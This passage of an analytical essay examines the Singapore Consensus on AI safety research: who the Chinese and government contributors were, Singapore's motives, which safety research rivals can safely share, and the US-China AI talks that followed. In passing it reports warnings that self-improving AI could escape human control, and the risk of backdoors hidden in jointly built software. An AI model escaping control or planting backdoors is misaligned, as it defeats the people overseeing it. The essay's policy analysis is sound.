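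Zeng, a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, has gone further than either. He told the Capitol Hill audience that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it, and that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a halt to it. He had also argued in China that safety should come first, in a conversation with a People's Daily commentator that appeared in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

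Zeng also suggested, less convincingly, that results by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may make provably safe AI impossible. Turing showed that no single procedure can settle certain questions about every possible program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, which is all the verification research in the Consensus requires.

### How close the institutions are to the state

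In February 2025, about ten weeks before the Singapore meeting, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The founders were Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government-affiliated think tanks.

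All 13 Chinese contributors came from founding institutions of CnAISDA, counting Fan, whom the PDF places at the Chinese Academy of Sciences without naming an institute. AI Frontiers lists Xue, Zeng and Wei Xu among the association's leaders. Its main public spokesperson has been Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who also heads the Tsinghua centre where Dong works. The Chinese group in Singapore therefore closely resembled a CnAISDA delegation, though its members attended as individuals.

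CnAISDA's official standing is less clear. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes it as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. In July 2025, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that CnAISDA's founders had acted "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had confirmed that support.

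Yet as of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget for the association. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Unlike the British institute, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

On an optimistic view, these scientists carry ideas to people in power. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and this has visibly happened at least once. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in proportion to capability. A year later the same planning official cited it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety.

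The top leadership has also begun to discuss the subject. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues take recent official language as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be having some influence. However, the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who contributed to neither edition of the Consensus. That July, he publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. The leadership evidently also hears about these risks from people outside the Singapore group, so it is difficult to attribute the official language to any one source.

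The scientists' influence also does not give them authority over policy. Xue's agreement in Singapore that researchers should study how to keep control of advanced AI does not oblige any Chinese ministry to fund the research or restrict a developer. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, and they describe the concerns of CnAISDA's members as a minority position in a policy community focused on growth. The same three writers concluded in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that the association had taken little substantive action.

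Pekingnology reports that Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", but Xue and Zeng are academics who advise the government. They are not fully independent of it, though. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and Xue's praise of Xi shows that a scholar can promote the government's message as well as advise it. On the evidence so far, it is useful to persuade the Chinese contributors, but outsiders can infer little from their agreement about what Beijing will do.

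### More senior people and more of the writing in 2026

The 2025 and 2026 editions each name 13 people from Chinese universities and institutes, but only Xue, Zhang and Wei Xu are in both groups.

| Institution | People in 2025 | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 | 5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 | 0 |
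| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 0 | 2 |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 0 | 1 |
| Fudan University | 0 | 1 |
| Zhejiang University | 0 | 1 |
| Total, universities and institutes | 13 | 13 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 4 |

Tsinghua's decline is slightly smaller than the listed affiliations suggest, because Andrew Yao, listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, is also a dean at Tsinghua. Even so, Shanghai AI Laboratory now had the largest group.

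Chinese representation grew most in the leadership, from two of the eight committee seats in 2025 to five of the 14 on the new Steering Committee, where Yao, Zhou and Tse joined Xue and Zhang. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner and one of its most outspoken scientists on AI risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

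Concordia AI's role grew even more in 2026. None of the five writing coordinators in 2025 had worked in China. In 2026, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of three lead writers, alongside Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. Ng was another of the seven coordinators and served in the secretariat with her colleague Jonathan Lee. Concordia AI, the organiser IMDA and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute were the only organisations with people in all three groups, the committee, the writers and the secretariat.

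These jobs probably matter more than extra names on the list would have, because they put people who follow Chinese research and policy for a living among the writers. They may well be why the companion report on agents could draw on so much Chinese material, such as Huawei's rules for its operating system.

### The same names on other statements

Many of these people had already agreed with one another at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023. Three of the four sat on the Consensus's 2025 committee, and all four sat on its 2026 committee.

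The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after the first Singapore meeting. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories to the dialogue's statement, 15 of whom had contributed to the 2025 Consensus. Xue, Zhang, Wei Xu, Lu and Tse came from the Chinese side. The other ten were Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Benjamin Prud'homme, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Robert Trager. Half of the 2026 Steering Committee had also signed (Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Tse, Xue, Yao and Zhang).

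Zeng and Hongjiang Zhang, the founding chairman of BAAI, also signed the dialogues' first three statements. Zhang is missing from the count of 13 because the 2025 Consensus lists him only under WIZ.AI and the One North Foundation. Ong Chen Hui of IMDA signed the 2024 Venice statement, which links the organiser of the Singapore meetings to the dialogues too. Tse, Yao and Zeng also appear on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*.

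Many of the same people took part in both the Consensus and the Shanghai statement, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate findings that Chinese and Western scientists agree. The Consensus adds almost nothing to what we know about Xue's or Zhang's views. The dialogues' statements are better evidence, because Xue and Zhang signed them personally and the demands are much stronger. For example, the 2024 Beijing statement called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, and the Shanghai statement called for red lines that outsiders can verify. Because the Consensus leaves out policy, it understates how much this group agrees on.

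The Consensus adds the eight Chinese contributors who signed none of the first four statements: Dai, Dong, Fan, Huang, Li, Rongwu Xu and the two Wangs. Some of them have ties to signatories. Jingyu Wang works at Xue's institute, and Dong works at the centre led by Fu Ying, who has signed three of the statements. Both could easily have received their invitations to Singapore through people who were already convinced.

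Neither list can show how common such concerns are among Chinese AI researchers. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that foreigners who assume there is no debate in China do so because they cannot read it, and that researchers there worry about AI much as people do elsewhere. If so, the signatories are less isolated than they look from abroad. But researchers can discuss a danger without thinking it likely, and a survey of those who attended neither set of meetings would be far more informative than another joint statement.

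## Which governments took part, and what the wide list was meant to show

The 2025 Consensus names nobody from a Chinese ministry or the US federal government. The only American official on the list, Jiahao Chen, worked for New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation.

Twenty of the 113 contributors worked for governments or international bodies, eight of them for Singapore. Most of the others came from AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments. Three were from the British institute, two each from the Japanese and Korean ones, and one from INESIA, the French equivalent. The remaining four worked for New York City, the EU AI Office, the Dutch economics ministry and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. These figures exclude state-funded research bodies such as Australia's CSIRO and Britain's ARIA, which had one contributor each.

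| Public body | People in 2025 | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA (Singapore) | 4 | 10 |
| Ministry of Digital Development and Information (Singapore) | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber Security Agency (Singapore) | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore AISI | 1 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 1 |
| Japan AISI | 2 | 1 |
| Korea AISI | 2 | 2 |
| INESIA (France) | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch economics ministry | 1 | 0 |
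| OECD | 1 | 0 |
| New York City | 1 | 0 |
| Ministry of Electronics and IT (India) | 0 | 1 |
| UN Development Programme | 0 | 1 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 0 | 2 |
| US federal bodies | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese ministries | 0 | 0 |

Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended. Song and colleagues wrote "participants from 11 countries", which is more accurate. "Leaders" suggests that 11 governments sent somebody important, but a Berkeley professor's attendance is enough for the United States to be counted among the 11.

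The US government's absence is odd because the country had its own safety institute in April 2025, inside the standards agency NIST, and the drafters had used a NIST document as a source. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the center had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The American officials with some of the best access to those models are missing from both editions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on AI risk management, but Tabassi had by then moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

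The Chinese state came a little closer to taking part in 2026, through contributors Liu Bo and Hu Naying. They work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT advises the ministry and helps to draft technical standards, so its staff probably know what the ministry is considering, but they do not decide policy. CAICT also looks for foreign partners itself. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, at a UN summit in Geneva, it launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for evaluating models.

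India's IT ministry and the UN Development Programme made the 2026 list more varied. But the number of people from public bodies, not counting Singapore's own staff, fell from 12 to nine, even with both CAICT researchers included.

### A reply to the Paris summit

Governments met in Paris in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, where the United States and the UK refused to sign the joint declaration. Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

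He was partly right. Davies reports that the countries that refused to sign objected to the declaration's lack of substance, not to safety, so their refusal was poor evidence of a split among experts. But the disagreement in Paris was between governments, and the US vice president, JD Vance, had used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. The list of researchers included no US federal official, so it cannot show that the US government agreed with other governments.

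Xue's statement was almost as broad. He saw a sign that "the global community is coming together" in "an era of geopolitical fragmentation". This is a fair description of the scientists in the room, most of whom were free not to attend, but it overstates how much their governments were coming together.

The Singapore minister had a more practical aim. In April 2025 Teo complained that important research often fails to reach policy discussions, and hoped that the day's work would "serve as a bridge" to them, beginning with a meeting of digital ministers a month later. The scientists would agree on the research and Singapore would take it to the politicians, which helps explain why a government published a document that leaves out policy.

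By the second meeting, on 18 May 2026, Teo thought the work had proved "very timely" because "the momentum has begun to shift". She did not say what had caused the shift. Three days earlier, Donald Trump had finished a visit to Beijing, where he and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI.

### Why Singapore wanted to be the host

Teo acknowledged in 2025 that Singapore may not design the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models. A year later she added that it "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the biggest spenders. It can instead offer a reputation for being careful, as it already does in aviation and finance. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and argued that companies choosing a site for an AI research centre should consider how well the place is governed.

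Singapore had a commercial motive. It was about to start accrediting private companies that test AI systems, and had already run a pilot to match such companies with customers. Better testing science would make that business more valuable. This doesn't make the Consensus less sound, but it helps explain why a small country paid for a meeting mostly about other countries' models.

Teo also worried that a country that relies on foreign AI may have little idea how the system works or who decided the terms of access. Singapore is too small to change this alone, but she argued that smaller countries could influence international norms together. Hosting the scientists gives Singapore some say in which problems they work on, which is more than its own AI industry could give it.

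Singapore was also one of the few places where both the United States and China would readily come. Teo said in 2025 that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and that AI safety had been a focus of its digital policy talks with China the year before. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials also offered the Consensus as a "common language" for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose working group on AI governance Singapore chairs.

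### Which research can rivals safely share?

The Singapore Consensus depends on the idea of areas of mutual interest, and the comparison with Boeing and Airbus works well for accidents. A crash puts people off flying in general, so each company gains when the other's aircraft are safe. The 2026 edition argues that, in the same way, a few well-known AI incidents anywhere could create enough unease to keep everyone from the technology's benefits.

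The comparison is weaker for safety techniques. Finding out why a wing cracked does not give a rival a better weapon, but a discovery that makes an AI model safer can also make it more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

For this part of the argument Song and colleagues rely on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The paper describes four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong for a country:

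- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country itself.
- It could reveal secrets. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are an obvious case, since designing a good test requires sensitive knowledge about the weapons.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

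Bucknall and colleagues concluded that two kinds of research may be suitable for cooperation. One is verification mechanisms, which are ways of checking that another party is keeping its promises, and the other is shared protocols, or agreed procedures. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a device that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It could do so because the device was simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

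The Consensus is somewhat more optimistic about cooperation. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, it includes "risk evaluations", qualified by the word "certain", among the areas where cooperation could benefit everyone. That is consistent with their paper only if "certain" excludes most tests involving weapons. Yet the 2026 edition puts studies of how much a model helps a would-be biological attacker among its most urgent priorities, so governments have good reason not to share some of the research that the contributors most want done.

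The paper also isn't independent support for the Consensus, because five of its 22 authors (Bengio, Mindermann, Saad Siddiqui, Fazl Barez and Robert Trager) contributed to the 2025 edition. None lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. The paper is a careful Western estimate of what both sides could safely share, and a Chinese team might well have had different concerns.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook the UK as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. The two governments had cooperated far less. The Singapore meeting brought together the people who were already most used to working with each other.

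### How far the word "consensus" is justified

The 2025 edition does not settle what policy should be or how likely loss of control is, so its consensus is narrow. Contributors who agree that the risk needs measuring could still disagree about whether to delay a model.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. By that definition, the Consensus is mostly coordination, because a laboratory in Shanghai and another in California could each work through the list without contacting each other.

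The 2026 edition makes bolder claims. It reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" and warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". It still describes itself as "not a policy document", but its summary argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. It also tells the leaders of the AI powers that agreeing to share information is in their interest. The company employees on the list may not all have chosen to call for more accountability for their employers.

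The word "global" is also open to objection, because in 2025 nobody came from an organisation based in any of the nine other countries then in ASEAN, or in Africa or India. Singapore's officials came close to making this criticism themselves. The IMDA authors wrote that early research should take account of regional needs, and that Southeast Asia has AI governance concerns that the Consensus does not cover. In 2026 Teo asked AI researchers and companies to "broaden participation", because a few countries build frontier AI and many more are affected by it.

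Which governments took part probably affects what ends up on the list. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. A meeting with more officials from poorer countries might therefore have produced different priorities, or a different kind of list altogether.

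One reply is that a list of problems in frontier AI has to come mainly from people who work on it. The United States and China have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. Another is that the organisers responded. The 2026 edition adds India and asks for safety tests in many languages, and Teo said the UN Development Programme was helping to connect the meeting with the UN dialogue. Both replies are reasonable, but the number of countries rose only modestly, from 11 to 13.

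### From a research list to official talks

The most direct result so far is the research funding that Teo welcomed in May 2026, if it arrives. She gave no amounts.

Singapore's diplomats have since gone well beyond research. On 26 September 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that this would be a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the UN's convention on climate change. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development, but he suggested that AI may need an international body to set technical standards, modelled on the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy.

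A month later the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a smaller step, a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents that interested countries and organisations could start, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). The 2026 edition also includes shared incident reporting among the priorities it applies to every area of risk. A voluntary pilot has a better chance than a treaty, because it can begin without the United States or China. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

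The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile started talking to each other. Their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Concordia AI newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after the Geneva meeting, which the two governments promised to end at the Beijing summit of May 2026. The best argument for having held the first Singapore meeting is probably that American and Chinese scientists were correcting the same draft in the middle of that freeze, when their governments had no regular talks on the subject.

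The new talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

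Before the Shenzhen summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, which would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) also reports that Bessent insisted American laboratories must keep their lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

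Testing methods and incident reports are both on the Singapore list, but the scientists may not deserve credit for the overlap. Neither Xinhua's announcement nor AsiaOne's report mentions the Singapore meetings. A simpler explanation is that rivals who want to cooperate a little tend to choose subjects on which they can reveal little, with or without a list.

Americans disagree about whether the talks are worth having. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doesn't expect Beijing to negotiate on safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends a narrow dialogue and as much pressure as possible through export controls. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued that talks help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Their argument doesn't depend on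 Chinese good faith, so it is easier to defend in Washington than an appeal to common interests. But the argument could also make Chinese scientists warier of speaking openly at meetings like Singapore's. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
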